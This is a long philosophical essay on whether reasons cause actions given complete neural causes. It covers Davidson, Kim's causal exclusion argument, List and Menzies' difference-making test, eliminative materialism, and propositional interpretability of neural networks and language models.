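The philosopher Carl Friedrich Gethmann saw advantages in having several vocabularies but thought it wasn't enough to use them side by side. "The will", for instance, is used in a causal vocabulary, as a sort of starter for actions, and also in the vocabulary of intentions. To find out whether it means the same in both, he said, we need a second-order language for comparing the two uses. He did not think anyone had one yet.

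Gethmann began with an idea from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A man poisons somebody by working a pump handle, and works the handle by moving his arm. Moving his arm is how he does the poisoning, not the cause of it. He suggested that events in the brain and muscles might sometimes be related in this way too, rather than as cause and effect.

The most useful suggestion in the discussion is probably that people reason by means of neural processes. An old adding machine adds by turning its wheels, and nobody asks whether the turning or the adding came first. Similarly, if the woman weighs her friend against her weekend by means of certain neural processes, those processes are not a competing cause that settles the decision before she does. But "by" only names the relation without explaining it. We can show how each turn of a wheel in the machine corresponds to a step in the sum, but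 nobody can yet show how the woman's neural processes correspond to steps in her reasoning.

### Whether brains decide

Gethmann also thought "the brain does H" was bad grammar, because the agent does H, with the help of the brain and other organs. The philosopher Volker Gerhardt agreed that it is the whole human being, not the brain, that acts, whether freely or unfreely.

The neuroscientist Max Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker developed this complaint into a systematic criticism of neuroscience. In *Reply to Professor Dennett and Professor Searle* (2006), they defended their charge that neuroscientists commit a "mereological fallacy", the mistake of ascribing to a part what makes sense only of the whole. An aeroplane flies, for example, but its engines don't. Some words for sensations do apply to parts, since a leg can hurt. But we ascribe thinking, wanting and deciding on the basis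 of what people and animals do. A little girl who thinks the cat is under the sofa goes to look for it, which no part of her brain can do.

If Bennett and Hacker are right, the claim that a person's brain decides before the person does makes no sense, so it cannot even be false. Singer told the Academy that we identify too little with our brains. Bennett and Hacker think that neuroscientists have replaced Descartes's immaterial mind with the brain and kept the rest of his picture. They say that Searle regards human beings as embodied brains, and they object that he would then, strictly speaking, weigh only three pounds, the weight of a brain.

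Dennett agreed that brains don't have full-blown beliefs. But he argued that parts of the brain engage in processes "strikingly like guessing, deciding, believing, jumping to conclusions", and that the likeness justifies stretching these words to cover them. A young child can sort of believe that her daddy is a doctor, and he suggested that a brain region can believe, in the same diluted sense, that the door in front of the person is open. Here Dennett is applying what he calls the intentional stance, in which we predict what something will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and aims. In his view, the stance has helped scientists break complicated abilities into simpler parts.

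Bennett and Hacker ask whether a part of the brain that sort of believes something has a reason to act, or only a sort of reason for a sort of action. They also discuss patients who have had the connection between their brain hemispheres cut. Roger Sperry and Michael Gazzaniga explained these patients' odd behaviour by saying that one hemisphere doesn't know what the other can see. Bennett and Hacker object that the severed connection and the hemispheres' different functions already explain the behaviour as well as anyone currently can, and that talk of knowing adds nothing.

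Ordinary usage cannot settle whether words like "believes" can apply to brain regions, because scientists often stretch words successfully. People did not always describe electricity as a current. A better test is what the stretched word lets us predict. "This region sort of believes that the door is open" is useful if we can use it to predict that the region's activity will change when the door closes, and that this change will affect where the person walks. It is misleading if somebody mistakes the region's sort-of belief for the person's own and concludes that the brain decided before the person did.

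### "The circuit decides"

People who study language models can run into the same difficulty. Suppose researchers find that when they disable a certain circuit, a model no longer refuses to help someone get into a neighbour's email account. They might say that this circuit decides whether to refuse, or that a feature in it wants to protect people's privacy.

Dennett could accept both sentences in his "sort of" sense if they led to good predictions. Nida-Rümelin would presumably treat them like the sentence about the plant. Searle would not count them as true on the basis of levels alone, since he would also require the process to have its meaning intrinsically, rather than because engineers find that reading convenient. Habermas would care most about whether the model as a whole can take part in giving and asking for reasons, and no single circuit does that.

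Bennett and Hacker would reject both sentences, but they treat computers differently from brains. In their view, even a computer as a whole doesn't literally calculate or remember, because calculating requires a grasp of concepts and rules. So someone who says that a computer decides is wrong, but hasn't confused a part with the whole. They compare computers to filing cabinets and slide rules, which can't answer questions about what they have done. They would need a further argument to cover a program that explains its answer and corrects it when someone points out a mistake.

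Researchers can use Gethmann's "by" to report that the model refuses by means of this circuit, which leaves open whether it refuses for a reason. "Wants" is harder to justify, because a creature that wants something will usually try another way if the first one fails, and a pattern in a model's activations doesn't try anything. The researchers can say instead that the model refuses more often when they strengthen the feature.

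### Whether separate vocabularies protect reasons

Habermas's view does block one bad argument for elimination, that there are no reasons because the word "reason" doesn't appear in a description of neurons. By the same argument, there would be no checkmate, because the word "checkmate" doesn't appear in a description of carved pieces of wood.

But a separate vocabulary isn't enough to save what it describes from elimination. Exorcists had one too, with rules for recognising a possession, and people stopped believing in demons even though nobody could translate it into neurology. If Habermas is right, reasons differ from demons in that we can't stop talking about them, because even scientists depend on reasons. According to Nida-Rümelin, for example, Singer said in an interview that when he argues with his children at home, he forgets that he is a neurophysiologist and blames them. This suggests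 that the vocabulary of reasons is very hard to give up, but not that what we say in it is true.

The vocabularies are also less separate than Habermas needs them to be. When doctors find that a tumour has cut an offender off from the social rules he once learned, the court has grounds to reconsider whether he could weigh those rules. The finding would be irrelevant if facts about brains had no bearing on reasons. The neurologist Hans-Jochen Heinze made a similar point at the Academy. He said that researchers can show directly how certain genetic variants affect attention and memory, so the relation between the biological and the mental is not mainly a problem about language, and we can only assess it empirically, case by case.

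Habermas relies on a connection between reasons and neurons. In the summary in Habermas Forum, he argues that it would be mysterious, in evolutionary terms, if people's understanding of themselves as free had no effect on their behaviour. He also argues that the brain interacts in both directions with culture, which he sees as a store of shared contents. So the news that a friend is ill must be able to affect the muscles of the woman's hand. Searle reports that Habermas wanted a better account of how this could happen without violating the conservation of energy. The distinction between two perspectives may explain why nobody can read the woman's reasons off her neurons, but it doesn't explain how a reason could contribute anything if physical causes were already enough to move her hand.

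## Whether sufficient physical causes leave reasons anything to do

One way to avoid the problem is to deny that reasons cause actions. If "she stayed because her friend was ill" doesn't name a cause, it can't compete with a neural explanation of what caused her to stay. Many philosophers took this view in the early 1960s. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, a history of the debate, they thought that even "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude" did not cite Gilbert's decision as a cause of his kneeling. On their account, a reason explains an action by showing what the person was up to, much as calling a strange chess move a gambit explains the move.

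Davidson overturned this consensus in 1963 with "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", the opening essay of the collection *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001).

### Davidson's "because"

Davidson thinks a reason for an action has two parts. One is an attitude in favour of actions of a certain kind, such as wanting to do them or thinking them a duty. The other is the belief that this action is of that kind. The woman wants her friend to have company and believes her friend will have it if she stays. Together, this desire and belief show what she saw in favour of staying.

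A reason can make sense of an action without explaining it. If she dislikes long train journeys but stayed only for her friend's sake, the dislike makes sense of her staying but doesn't explain it. For Davidson, the difference is that only her concern for her friend caused her to stay. In his own example, somebody poisons Charles and has two motives: to save him pain and to get him out of the way. The poisoner may be wrong about which motive led to the act, so there must be a fact about which one did. Both motives make sense of the act, so that alone doesn't settle which one led to it.

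This is not a proof. Davidson claims only that causation explains the "because" and that nobody had offered a satisfactory alternative.

Davidson's opponents objected that causes require laws, and that no strict law connects reasons with actions. People who receive the same threat, for instance, don't all respond in the same way. Davidson replied that a law must cover the two events under some description, but not necessarily the one we use. Suppose a hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times* causes a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*. Nobody would look for a law connecting events reported on those pages. Similarly, the laws that cover reasons and actions may describe them in neurological, chemical or physical terms.

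This answer allows reasons to be causes in a world governed by physical laws. It also makes the problem more pressing, because if the law uses the neurological description, the reason may seem to have no causal role.

### The man on the ladder

The wind blows a man's hat onto a roof, and he climbs a ladder to get it. Malcolm (1968), in *The Conceivability of Mechanism*, asks what would happen to the explanation that he climbs to get his hat if neurophysiologists had a complete theory of human movement. The theory would consist of laws of the form "whenever an organism of structure S is in state q, it makes movement m", and would not mention hats, wants or purposes.

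Malcolm first argues that such a theory couldn't refute the principle behind the everyday explanation. If a man wants his hat back, believes that he must climb a ladder to get it, and nothing stops him, such as a missing ladder or a fear of heights, then he will climb. This is part of what "wants" means. If nothing stopped him and he still didn't climb, we would conclude that he didn't really want the hat. No experiment could prove the principle false, but a neurophysiological theory might show that it never applies to anybody.

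Malcolm believes that a complete neural theory would leave reasons nothing to do. If a man's neural states fully account for his movements as he climbs a ladder to get his hat, he would have climbed it in just the same way without any intention of getting the hat. It would therefore be false that he climbed because he wanted it. And since purposes that never affect behaviour would not be purposes, a consistent mechanist has to say that people don't have any. Malcolm does not welcome this result. He argues that nobody could then assert the theory, because asserting something is an intentional act.

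The weak point is the claim that the man would have climbed even if he hadn't wanted his hat. A sufficient cause guarantees its effect if it occurs, but the man's neural state might not have occurred without that desire. Alvin Goldman made this reply almost immediately. He accepted that a desire causes an action only if the action would not have happened without it, but denied that sufficient neural causes make desires unnecessary. If, by the laws of nature, the man is in neural state q if and only if he wants his hat, then without that desire he would not have been in q and would have stayed on the ground.

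Malcolm had considered the stronger claim that the intention is identical with a state of the brain, and dismissed it as meaningless. He said that to check it, scientists would have to find out whether the intention was located in the brain. But Goldman's reply requires only that the one doesn't occur without the other, not that the two are identical.

*Mechanism and Rationality* (Williamson 1988) defends Malcolm's side with the example of a man whose arm goes up in a restaurant. We assume he is signalling to the waiter, until a neurophysiologist tells us that a freak epileptic discharge contracted the muscles. Williamson then imagines that scientists give us twenty volumes on the neural pathways behind an ordinary raised arm, and finds it hard to see what difference this would make. But the pathways in the twenty volumes may carry the man's reasons, which the discharge bypasses.

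### From two explanations to one

In Goldman's reply, the man's desire and his neural state are two causes, each enough to send him up the ladder. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim thought this arrangement unstable and reopened the debate in 1989 with *Mechanism, purpose, and explanatory exclusion*. Two assassins may happen to shoot the same person at the same moment, but it would be very odd if every human action had two sufficient causes in this way. The desire and the neural state might instead be two parts of a single cause, but then neither would be sufficient by itself. The desire also doesn't seem to act on the muscles directly, which Kim compares to telekinesis, so it must work through the brain. Kim concluded that an event can't have two complete and independent explanations, so either the desire and the neural state are identical or one depends on the other.

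Kim at first thought that a pain could cause fear because the pain supervenes on a brain state, which causes another brain state on which the fear supervenes. He later rejected this solution, and Moore (2016), in *Explanatory exclusion and mental explanation*, quotes him as calling it "an empty verbal ploy". The first brain state causes the second, and also calling the pain a derivative cause does not change what happens.

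Kim's later argument has become known as the causal exclusion argument. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* describes it as the leading objection to non-reductive physicalism, the view that mental states depend on physical ones without being identical to them. Applied to the woman, it goes like this:

1. *Physical completeness.* The opening of her hand has a sufficient physical cause, a state of her brain.
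2. *Distinctness.* Her having the reason is not the same thing as that brain state, although it supervenes on it.
3. *No systematic double causation.* If an event has a sufficient cause, nothing distinct from it at that time causes the event too, except in coincidences like that of the two assassins, and our actions are not all coincidences.
4. Therefore her having the reason did not cause her hand to open.

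To reach the redescription thesis, we also have to say how causes are related to explanations:

5. *Explanatory realism.* A reason explains an event only if it stands in some real relation to the event, and the relation that counts here is causation.
6. Therefore her having the reason does not explain why her hand opened.

She could still have had the reason, and it could still be convenient to mention it. So Kim's argument leads to Malcolm's conclusion that people have no purposes only if Malcolm is also right that a purpose must have effects. Kim's argument doesn't depend on determinism. If chance plays a part in the brain, the physical state still fixes the probability that her hand will open, and the question is what the reason could add to that.

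One way to avoid the conclusion is to reject the premise of physical completeness. Williamson does this, holding that rational action requires physical indeterminism. But indeterminism helps only if reasons settle what physical causes leave open, and nobody has found a movement that is settled this way.

Some neuroscientists talk of "downward causation". Liljenström (2025), in *Circular causality in volition*, criticises the common assumption in neuroscience that mental states have no effect on neural processes, and describes how a network's large-scale activity influences its cells. He says that to demonstrate downward causation, researchers must show that changes in higher-level variables reliably affect what happens at lower levels. They could show this without finding a gap in the physical causes, because large-scale activity is itself the activity of many cells.

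### Identity theory

Identity theorists reject the premise that reasons are distinct from physical causes. They hold that having a reason is a state of the brain, so there is no second cause to exclude. The strongest form of the theory identifies each kind of mental state with a kind of brain state, so that wanting a sick friend to have company is the same pattern of neural activity in everybody. This is implausible, because the professors who got out of bed for the same vote had different patterns of neural activity.

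According to Davidson's anomalous monism, every particular mental event is also a physical event, but no strict laws connect mental kinds with physical kinds. This allows for the differences between professors, but it leaves open whether an event's mental properties affect what it causes, since only some of an event's properties do. If a birthday present falls on somebody's foot, it hurts because it is heavy, not because it is a present. Similarly, the event in the woman's brain may open her hand because of its electrical properties, and its being the thought of a sick friend may make no difference. Williamson's complaint that Goldman's and Davidson's theories turn the mental into an epiphenomenon, a by-product without effects of its own, is best understood in this way.

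Moore finds a different weakness in theories that identify the mental with the physical. He proposes that any one causal relation has at most one complete explanation. Suppose people sleep because the brain is remodelling its connections. Moore thinks that if this explanation is complete, we no longer need to say that they sleep because they are tired. An identity theorist who says both explanations describe the same causal relation therefore makes the mental one superfluous. Moore considers this an advantage for theories that keep the mental and the physical distinct.

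The principle seems too strict, because an explanation we don't need for one purpose may be the one we need for another. We can leave out tiredness if we only want to know how a particular night's sleep came about. But if we want to know what would have kept the sleeper awake, we may learn more from her tiredness than from a list of synapses.

### Program explanation

In 1990 the philosophers Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit replied to Kim while accepting much of what he says about causes. In their example, water boils in a sealed flask and the glass cracks. A particular molecule cracks it by hitting a particular bond hard enough to break it. The temperature of the water doesn't break the bond itself. Still, the flask cracked because the water was boiling, since at that temperature some molecule or other was almost certain to break a bond. Jackson and Pettit say that the molecule produces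 the crack and the temperature *programs for* it.

The woman's reason may be related to her neurons in the same way. The reason ensured that her brain would be in one of the many states that lead her to put down the bag, and the particular state it was in produced the action. On this view, the premise to reject is explanatory realism, at least if it means that only the property that produces an effect can explain it.

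Program explanation is enough to refute the redescription thesis as this debate has defined it. Someone who knows the path of the molecule but not the temperature doesn't know that another molecule would have cracked the flask if this one had missed. The temperature therefore explains something the path doesn't, even if it isn't a further cause. But readers who agree with Davidson that reasons are causes may feel that Jackson and Pettit concede too much if reasons explain behavior only in this way.

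### Proportional causes

Stephen Yablo replied in 1992 that reasons can still be causes. In his example, a pigeon trained to peck only at red things pecks at a crimson target. The target's being crimson was enough to make the pigeon peck, so the exclusion principle implies that its being red was not a cause. But its being red seems to be the cause, rather than its being crimson. Saying that the pigeon pecked because the target was crimson wrongly suggests that it would have ignored a scarlet one.

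Yablo thinks that a cause should be proportional to its effect, with enough detail to bring about the effect and no more. He compares a mental state and its neural realisation to red and crimson. Crimson is a way of being red, so the two don't compete the way the assassins do. He therefore rejects the ban on double causation where one cause is a more specific version of the other. The same idea made addition a better explanation of Beckermann's adder than any one route of the current.

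In *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, List and Menzies turned this idea into a test that doesn't rely on the comparison with colours. The effect must occur in the situations most similar to the actual one in which the cause is present, and must not occur in the most similar ones in which the cause is absent. List later applied the same test to a voter's raised arm.

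They illustrate it with a drug that patients can take in doses of 0, 50, 100, 150 or 200 mg, and that cures them at 150 mg or more. A patient takes 150 mg and recovers. Taking at least 150 mg made the difference. Taking more than 50 mg did not, because 100 mg would have failed, and neither did taking exactly 150 mg, because 200 mg would also have worked.

### Four brain states

To simplify the woman's case, suppose her brain could be in only four states. In n1 and n2 she believes that her friend is ill and wants her friend to have company, which is her reason for staying. In n3 and n4 she doesn't have this reason. On Friday evening her brain was in n1. The table shows what she would do in each state under two assumptions about how her brain works.

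| Brain state | Has the reason | If both n1 and n2 lead to staying | If only n1 leads to staying |
|---|---|---|---|
| n1 (actual) | Yes | Stays | Stays |
| n2 | Yes | Stays | Leaves |
| n3 | No | Leaves | Leaves |
| n4 | No | Leaves | Leaves |

Suppose first that n1 and n2 both lead to staying, and that a situation with n2 would differ only negligibly from the actual one. The reason passes the test because she stays whenever she has it, in n1 and n2, and leaves whenever she lacks it, in n3 and n4. The state n1 fails because if her brain had not been in n1, it could easily have been in n2, and she would still have stayed. So the reason made the difference and n1 did not, even though n1 was sufficient. List and Menzies call this downwards exclusion, because the higher-level cause excludes the lower-level one.

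Now suppose that only n1 leads her to stay. The reason fails the test, because she also has it in n2 and leaves. The neural state n1 passes, because she stays in n1 and leaves in each of the other three states. So the neural state now excludes the reason, which reverses the earlier verdict.

Both can also pass. Suppose again that only n1 leads to staying, but that n2 is less similar to the actual situation than n1 is, though still more similar than n3 or n4. To test the reason, we now look only at n1 for what happens when she has it, and there she stays. When she lacks it she leaves, so the reason passes. Without n1, the most similar case is n2, where she leaves, so n1 passes too. List and Menzies prove that the higher-level and lower-level causes can coexist only if a small change in how the brain realises the reason would have prevented the action. The exclusion principle is therefore true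 of some systems and false of others, and philosophers can't tell which just by analysing the concept of a cause.

Which assumption fits may depend on what we want to explain. The woman would probably still have stayed if her neurons had fired in a slightly different pattern. But the exact pattern may have made the difference in why her little finger left the strap a few milliseconds before her ring finger, and her friend's illness doesn't explain that timing.

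List and Menzies borrow a real example from the philosopher James Woodward. Richard Andersen and colleagues at the California Institute of Technology recorded single neurons in a part of the monkey brain that encodes where the animal intends to reach. Using the neurons' average firing rates, a program predicted which of eight targets a monkey would reach for and was right 67.5 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing. Many different sequences of firing give the same average rate, so the intention seems to correspond to the rate rather than the exact sequence. This suggests that a monkey's intention to reach is like the woman's reason when n1 and n2 both work. But predicting from averages doesn't show that the exact sequence makes no difference, especially when the predictions are wrong about a third of the time. To test this, researchers would have to change the sequence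 while keeping the rate the same.

Much depends on which situations count as most similar. Suppose that if the woman's brain had not been in n1, it would have been in n3 rather than n2. Then n1 would make a difference even on the first assumption. List and Menzies answer that people generally expect higher-level causal claims to stay true when the physical details change. People do talk this way, but Kim could say that this doesn't settle what moved her hand. Jäger, in *List and Menzies on High-Level Causation*, doubts that they have shown the exclusion principle to be false of difference-making, and develops an alternative from Yablo's work. Shapiro, in *Mental Manipulations and the Problem of Causal Exclusion*, agrees with List and Menzies that Kim relies on a tendentious idea of causation, but thinks they put too much weight on whether a higher-level cause is sensitive to how it is realised.

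### Production and dependence

Kim could accept every entry in the table. He takes a cause to be something that generates or produces its effect, which he considers a stronger relation than dependence. The table shows that staying depends on the reason, and this may make the reason relevant to an explanation. But n2 is only a state her brain might have been in. That evening it was in n1, which produced the movement. For Kim, what would have happened in n2 can't make the reason a cause of her hand's movement in n1.

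List and Menzies reply that nobody has said clearly what production is. It can't just mean that the cause guarantees the effect under many different conditions. A man who takes a contraceptive pill is guaranteed not to get pregnant, but the pill isn't why. Kim could require something more physical, such as a transfer of energy from cause to effect. This would exclude the pill, but it doesn't fit the woman letting go of the strap well. Her muscles need a steady stream of nerve signals to hold on, and her grip relaxes when the signals stop. The neural cause of her letting go is partly that some cells stopped firing, which doesn't transfer energy to anything. If this counts as production, then production must include some dependence.

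Kim also had to explain why molecules don't exclude neurons in the same way. He answered in 1998 that a whole can have causal powers that its parts lack. A table that weighs ten kilograms can break a toe, though none of its molecules could. In his view, exclusion threatens only a property that competes with another property of the same thing, as her having the reason competes with n1. This protects neurons from exclusion by their molecules, but it also means that neuroscience can't support the argument just by going down to smaller and smaller parts.

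The philosopher Ned Hall argued in 2004 that people have two notions of cause, production and dependence, and he may be right. Both are useful. Engineers asking how a blow travelled through a bridge are interested in production, while doctors running a drug trial are interested in dependence, because they want to know whether patients recover who would otherwise have stayed ill. "Why did she stay?" is usually closer to the doctors' question. Her friend wants to know whether she would have gone if the illness had been a false alarm, not how the signals reached her fingers.

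### When the redescription thesis follows

Physical completeness implies the redescription thesis only if we also assume that a person's having a reason is distinct from her brain state, that only what produces a movement causes it, that two distinct states don't regularly produce the same movement, and that only what produces a movement can explain it. Brain scans don't support any of these assumptions. The last is the hardest to defend, because the fact that the water in a flask was boiling explains why the flask cracked, whether or not temperature produces anything.

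For someone who takes causes to be difference-makers, the thesis holds only in particular cases. If neuroscientists found that the woman would have left had she been in n2, with the same belief and concern for her friend, then "she had a reason to stay" would be true of her but would not explain why she stayed. They would have to learn this by studying her brain, since it does not follow from the fact that her brain is physical. The same goes for a language model, where researchers can change the internal states and see what happens.

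Someone who accepts Kim's whole argument can still keep Davidson's distinction between the reason she acted on and the one she merely had. Kim could say that the brain state that realised her concern for her friend produced the movement, and that the one that realised her dislike of trains did not. To test this, neuroscientists would have to change one of the two states, leave the other alone, and see whether she still puts down her bag, which is much the same test that List and Menzies would ask for.

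## Whether a network could turn out to contain no beliefs

The woman's concern for her friend and her dislike of trains might not have separate counterparts in her brain, in which case neuroscientists could not change the first and leave the second alone. A brain might even contain nothing that corresponds to a belief or a desire. A reasons explanation presupposes both, since "she stayed because her friend was ill" implies that she believed her friend was ill and wanted to help. If there are no beliefs or desires, every such explanation is false and the elimination thesis is true. This is a better argument for the thesis than one from the mere existence of a mechanism, because it depends on what the mechanism is like.

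### Churchland's case against belief

Philosophers use the term "propositional attitudes" for states such as believing, wanting or fearing that something is so. Churchland (1981), in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, argued that these states belong to folk psychology, our common-sense theory of the mind, and that this theory is probably false. His position, eliminative materialism, is that neuroscience will eventually replace folk psychology, as chemistry replaced alchemy, instead of finding beliefs and desires in the brain.

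Churchland compares the laws of folk psychology with those of physics to show that folk psychology is a theory. If a net force f acts on an object of mass m, the object accelerates at f/m. If someone believes that p, and believes that if p then q, they will believe that q, unless they are confused or distracted. The first law relies on relations between numbers and the second on relations between propositions, but both are general claims about the world that could be wrong.

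Churchland thinks folk psychology performs badly. It explains almost nothing about sleep, mental illness or how infants learn before they can speak. People once used it to explain the wind and the sea as well, and they are hardly better at explaining one another with it than Sophocles was. It also has no visible connection to the sciences that explain the body. He concludes only that it is a serious candidate for elimination.

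Some of these complaints carry little weight. An account of why people stay at home with sick friends doesn't have to explain sleep, for example. Dennett (1991), in *Two Contrasts*, agreed that any part of folk psychology might be overthrown, but he called it a craft rather than a theory, and an extraordinarily powerful source of predictions. People can be good at a craft and have false theories about it. Many cooks have made good steaks while wrongly believing that searing meat seals in the juices.

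Churchland makes a stronger point against people who defend beliefs as higher-level states, like the adding that a chip does. An alchemist faced with modern chemistry could have defended "ensouled by mercury" in the same way, by saying that it is a functional state which consists in reflecting light, melting when heated and so on, and that many materials can be in it. Almost any theory could be saved like this, so defining belief by its role isn't enough. The definition also has to help us predict things. Belief seems to pass this test, since we can predict that professors who believe their vote matters will tend to get out of bed to vote, however their brains are wired.

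Critics say that eliminative materialism defeats itself. They argue that a sentence is meaningless unless it expresses a belief, so if there are no beliefs, "there are no beliefs" means nothing. Paul Churchland replies that this assumes a belief-based theory of meaning, which he disputes. He borrows a parallel from the philosopher Patricia Churchland. In the seventeenth century, people thought that a vital spirit made living things alive. They could have argued that if a sceptic were right, he would have no vital spirit, and so would be dead and unable to speak. That argument would also have assumed the theory in dispute.

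The parallel answers the charge about meaning. But the sceptic looks right to us because biologists later explained life without the spirit, whereas nobody has yet explained assertion or evidence without belief. Churchland expects mature neuroscience to fill this gap with new standards for good thinking. He imagines people whose brains exchange signals through implants and whose libraries hold recordings of neural activity instead of sentences.

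### Beliefs that come one at a time

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) made a more specific argument in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*. They identified an assumption about beliefs in folk psychology, called it propositional modularity, and described networks that violate it.

Propositional modularity is the claim that beliefs and other propositional attitudes are functionally discrete, have meaning, and play a causal role in producing other attitudes and behaviour. "Functionally discrete" means that a person can gain, lose or use one belief without the others. For example, Henry may wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Inspector Clouseau believes that the butler claims to have stayed at the village hotel and come back on the morning train. He also believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train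 no longer runs. Either belief could lead him to conclude that the butler is lying, and we assume there is a fact about which one he used.

Davidson's distinction between a reason someone had and the reason they acted on also requires that one reason can cause the action while the other plays no part in it. If propositional modularity is false of a system, there may be no fact about which of its reasons it acted on.

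### Sixteen sentences in 73 numbers

To show how modularity could fail, Ramsey and colleagues trained a network to sort sixteen sentences about animals into ten true and six false ones. It had sixteen input units, four hidden units and one output unit. Eight of the inputs coded the animal and eight coded what it was said to have.

| Sentence | Animal | Attribute | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
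| Dogs have fur | 11000011 | 00001111 | True |
| Cats have fur | 11001100 | 00001111 | True |
| Fish have fins | 11110000 | 00001100 | True |
| Fish have fleas | 11110000 | 00111111 | False |
| Fish have eggs (added later) | 11110000 | 11001000 | True |

In a network of this kind, each hidden unit multiplies every input by a weight and adds the results together with a constant, its bias. An S-shaped function s then squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

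h_j = s(b_j + w_1j·x_1 + w_2j·x_2 + … + w_16j·x_16)

The output unit does the same with the four hidden units. The network therefore has 68 weights (64 + 4) and 5 biases, or 73 numbers in all. An automatic procedure adjusted these numbers until the output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. The trained network also gave the right answers for "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales", which were not in its training set.

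None of the network's 73 weights and biases is the belief that dogs have fur. Each one helps to store many sentences, and every answer depends on many weights and biases. The codes for all three animals begin with 11, for instance, so the weights from the first two inputs contribute to every answer. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether the network's stored information about fur played a part in its answer about fleas.

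They then trained a second network on the same sentences plus "Fish have eggs". It differed from the first in many places, but they could not identify any part of it as the added belief. They also point out that countless different networks could store the information that dogs have fur while having nothing in common that a network theorist could describe. This last point is weak, because a chip and an old adding machine both add, even though they have nothing in common that an electrician could describe.

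They argue that if networks like these turn out to be the best account of human belief and memory, there are no beliefs, just as there is no caloric, the fluid that people once thought heat consisted of. They don't argue that the networks are the best account. Their claim covers only networks that spread information widely, have no units that stand for anything in particular, and serve as models of thinking itself rather than of the hardware beneath it.

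Even if beliefs are not as we thought, whether to conclude that there are no beliefs is a judgement call, as Ramsey and colleagues admit. Ptolemy was badly wrong about the planets, but the planets exist. The philosopher William Lycan was willing to give up large parts of what we say about belief and still call what remained "belief". Ramsey and colleagues object that on such a liberal view we might as well say that phlogiston exists and is really oxygen.

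### Whether shared weights rule out separate beliefs

The comparison between the two networks proves less than it seems to, because a distributed network can gain one sentence at a time. The ninth input is on for "eggs" and off for the other seven attributes, so its four weights don't affect the outputs for the original sixteen sentences. Someone could therefore add "Fish have eggs" to the first network by changing only those weights, choosing them so that each hidden unit receives the same total as it does for "Dogs have fur". The output for "Fish have eggs" would then be above 0.9. Training didn't add the sentence this way, and the change would also affect the answer to "Dogs have eggs".

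Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the Fate of Folk Psychology*, attack a principle that they find behind the argument. The principle is that if the units and connections that store one representation are active, everything else stored in them is active too. They built a network as a counterexample, but simple arithmetic also shows how the principle can fail. Suppose a network has only two weights, u and v, and its output is u·x + v·y. Question A is the input (1, 1) and question B is the input (1, −1). With u = 2 and v = 1, the answer to A is 3 and the answer to B is 1, and both weights contribute to both answers. But the pair of weights is also a sum of two parts:

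(2, 1) = 1.5 × (1, 1) + 0.5 × (1, −1)

When the input is A, the second part, which stores the answer to B, contributes 0.5 × (1 − 1) = 0, even though both weights are in use. If someone increases the 1.5 to 2.5, the weights become (3, 2). This changes both weights but only one answer, since A now gives 5 and B still gives 1.

The separate parts here are not truly distributed, since each lies along its own direction, and a defender of the 1990 argument could object on that basis. But folk psychology never implied that beliefs occupy separate wires. A more serious limitation is that two weights can hold only two perfectly separate items before they start to interfere with each other.

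Ramsey and colleagues conceded that they could not rule out a hidden discrete code, and that finding one would seriously undermine their argument. They also considered whether beliefs might be patterns of activation. In their first network, for example, "Dogs have fur" sets the four hidden units to (21, 75, 73, 12), a distinct point in a four-dimensional space. They replied that these patterns are too brief to be beliefs. Most people have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, even while asleep, but a network has a pattern only while it is processing the sentence. Dispositions to produce the patterns do last, but Ramsey and colleagues argued that these can't be beliefs either, because nothing would correspond to Clouseau's using his disposition about the hotel and not the one about the train.

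The two proposals work better together. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that a network's weights encode its standing beliefs and its activations encode its current judgements. On this view, Clouseau has both beliefs all along, and the operative belief is the one that becomes active as he draws his conclusion. The 1990 networks could hardly have shown this, because they took in one sentence and produced one number without drawing intermediate conclusions.

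### Whether beliefs need parts at all

Dennett (1991) rejects the demand for discrete parts. *Real Patterns* asks whether there really are beliefs, and treats them as patterns that we can see when we interpret what people do. Stich, in *Connectionism, Realism, and realism*, contrasts this with the philosopher Jerry Fodor's stronger view that the inner causes of behaviour divide up in roughly the way our beliefs do. Interpreting the woman as believing that her friend is ill makes good sense of what she says and does. If Dennett is right, that is enough for her to have the belief, however tangled her neurons are. Similarly, Frances Egan points out in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* that although physicists find no tables or chairs among the particles, it doesn't follow that there are none.

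This seems enough to save belief, but it may not save every fact about which reasons a person acts on. Ramsey and colleagues describe Alice, who wants to send some emails from her office and also wants to talk to her research assistant there. She may go only because of the assistant. But if she hadn't wanted to see him, she might have gone to send the emails, so her behaviour would look the same either way. To find out which desire she acted on, we would have to look for something inside her that was active in one case and not in the other.

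### Reading attitudes from a language model

Researchers can now look for a hidden code inside language models. Chalmers calls for propositional interpretability, which means explaining a system's mechanisms and behaviour in terms of its attitudes to propositions. Finding active concepts isn't enough, because a model in which "kill" and "humans" are active could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Identifying a whole proposition still doesn't show the model's attitude to it. A model that represents a group of people as often unable to get loans might be registering this as a fact or pursuing it as a goal.

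Chalmers proposes a "thought log" that would list a system's most important attitudes over time. A log for a chess program might record the goal of winning, the judgement, with 80 per cent confidence, that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. A more ambitious version, "reason logging", would also show which earlier attitudes played a substantial role in forming later ones. This would be a record of the system's operative reasons. Nobody can yet produce one for a language model, and Chalmers expects the research programme to take decades.

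Some of the results he reviews seem to show discrete beliefs. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on the board game Othello and found that they could use probes to read from its activations which squares held black or white pieces. When they changed the representation of one square from black to white, the network's next moves fit the altered board. In 2024, Jiahai Feng and colleagues decoded statements such as "Greg lives in Italy" using three probes, one for names, one for countries, and one for which name goes with which country.

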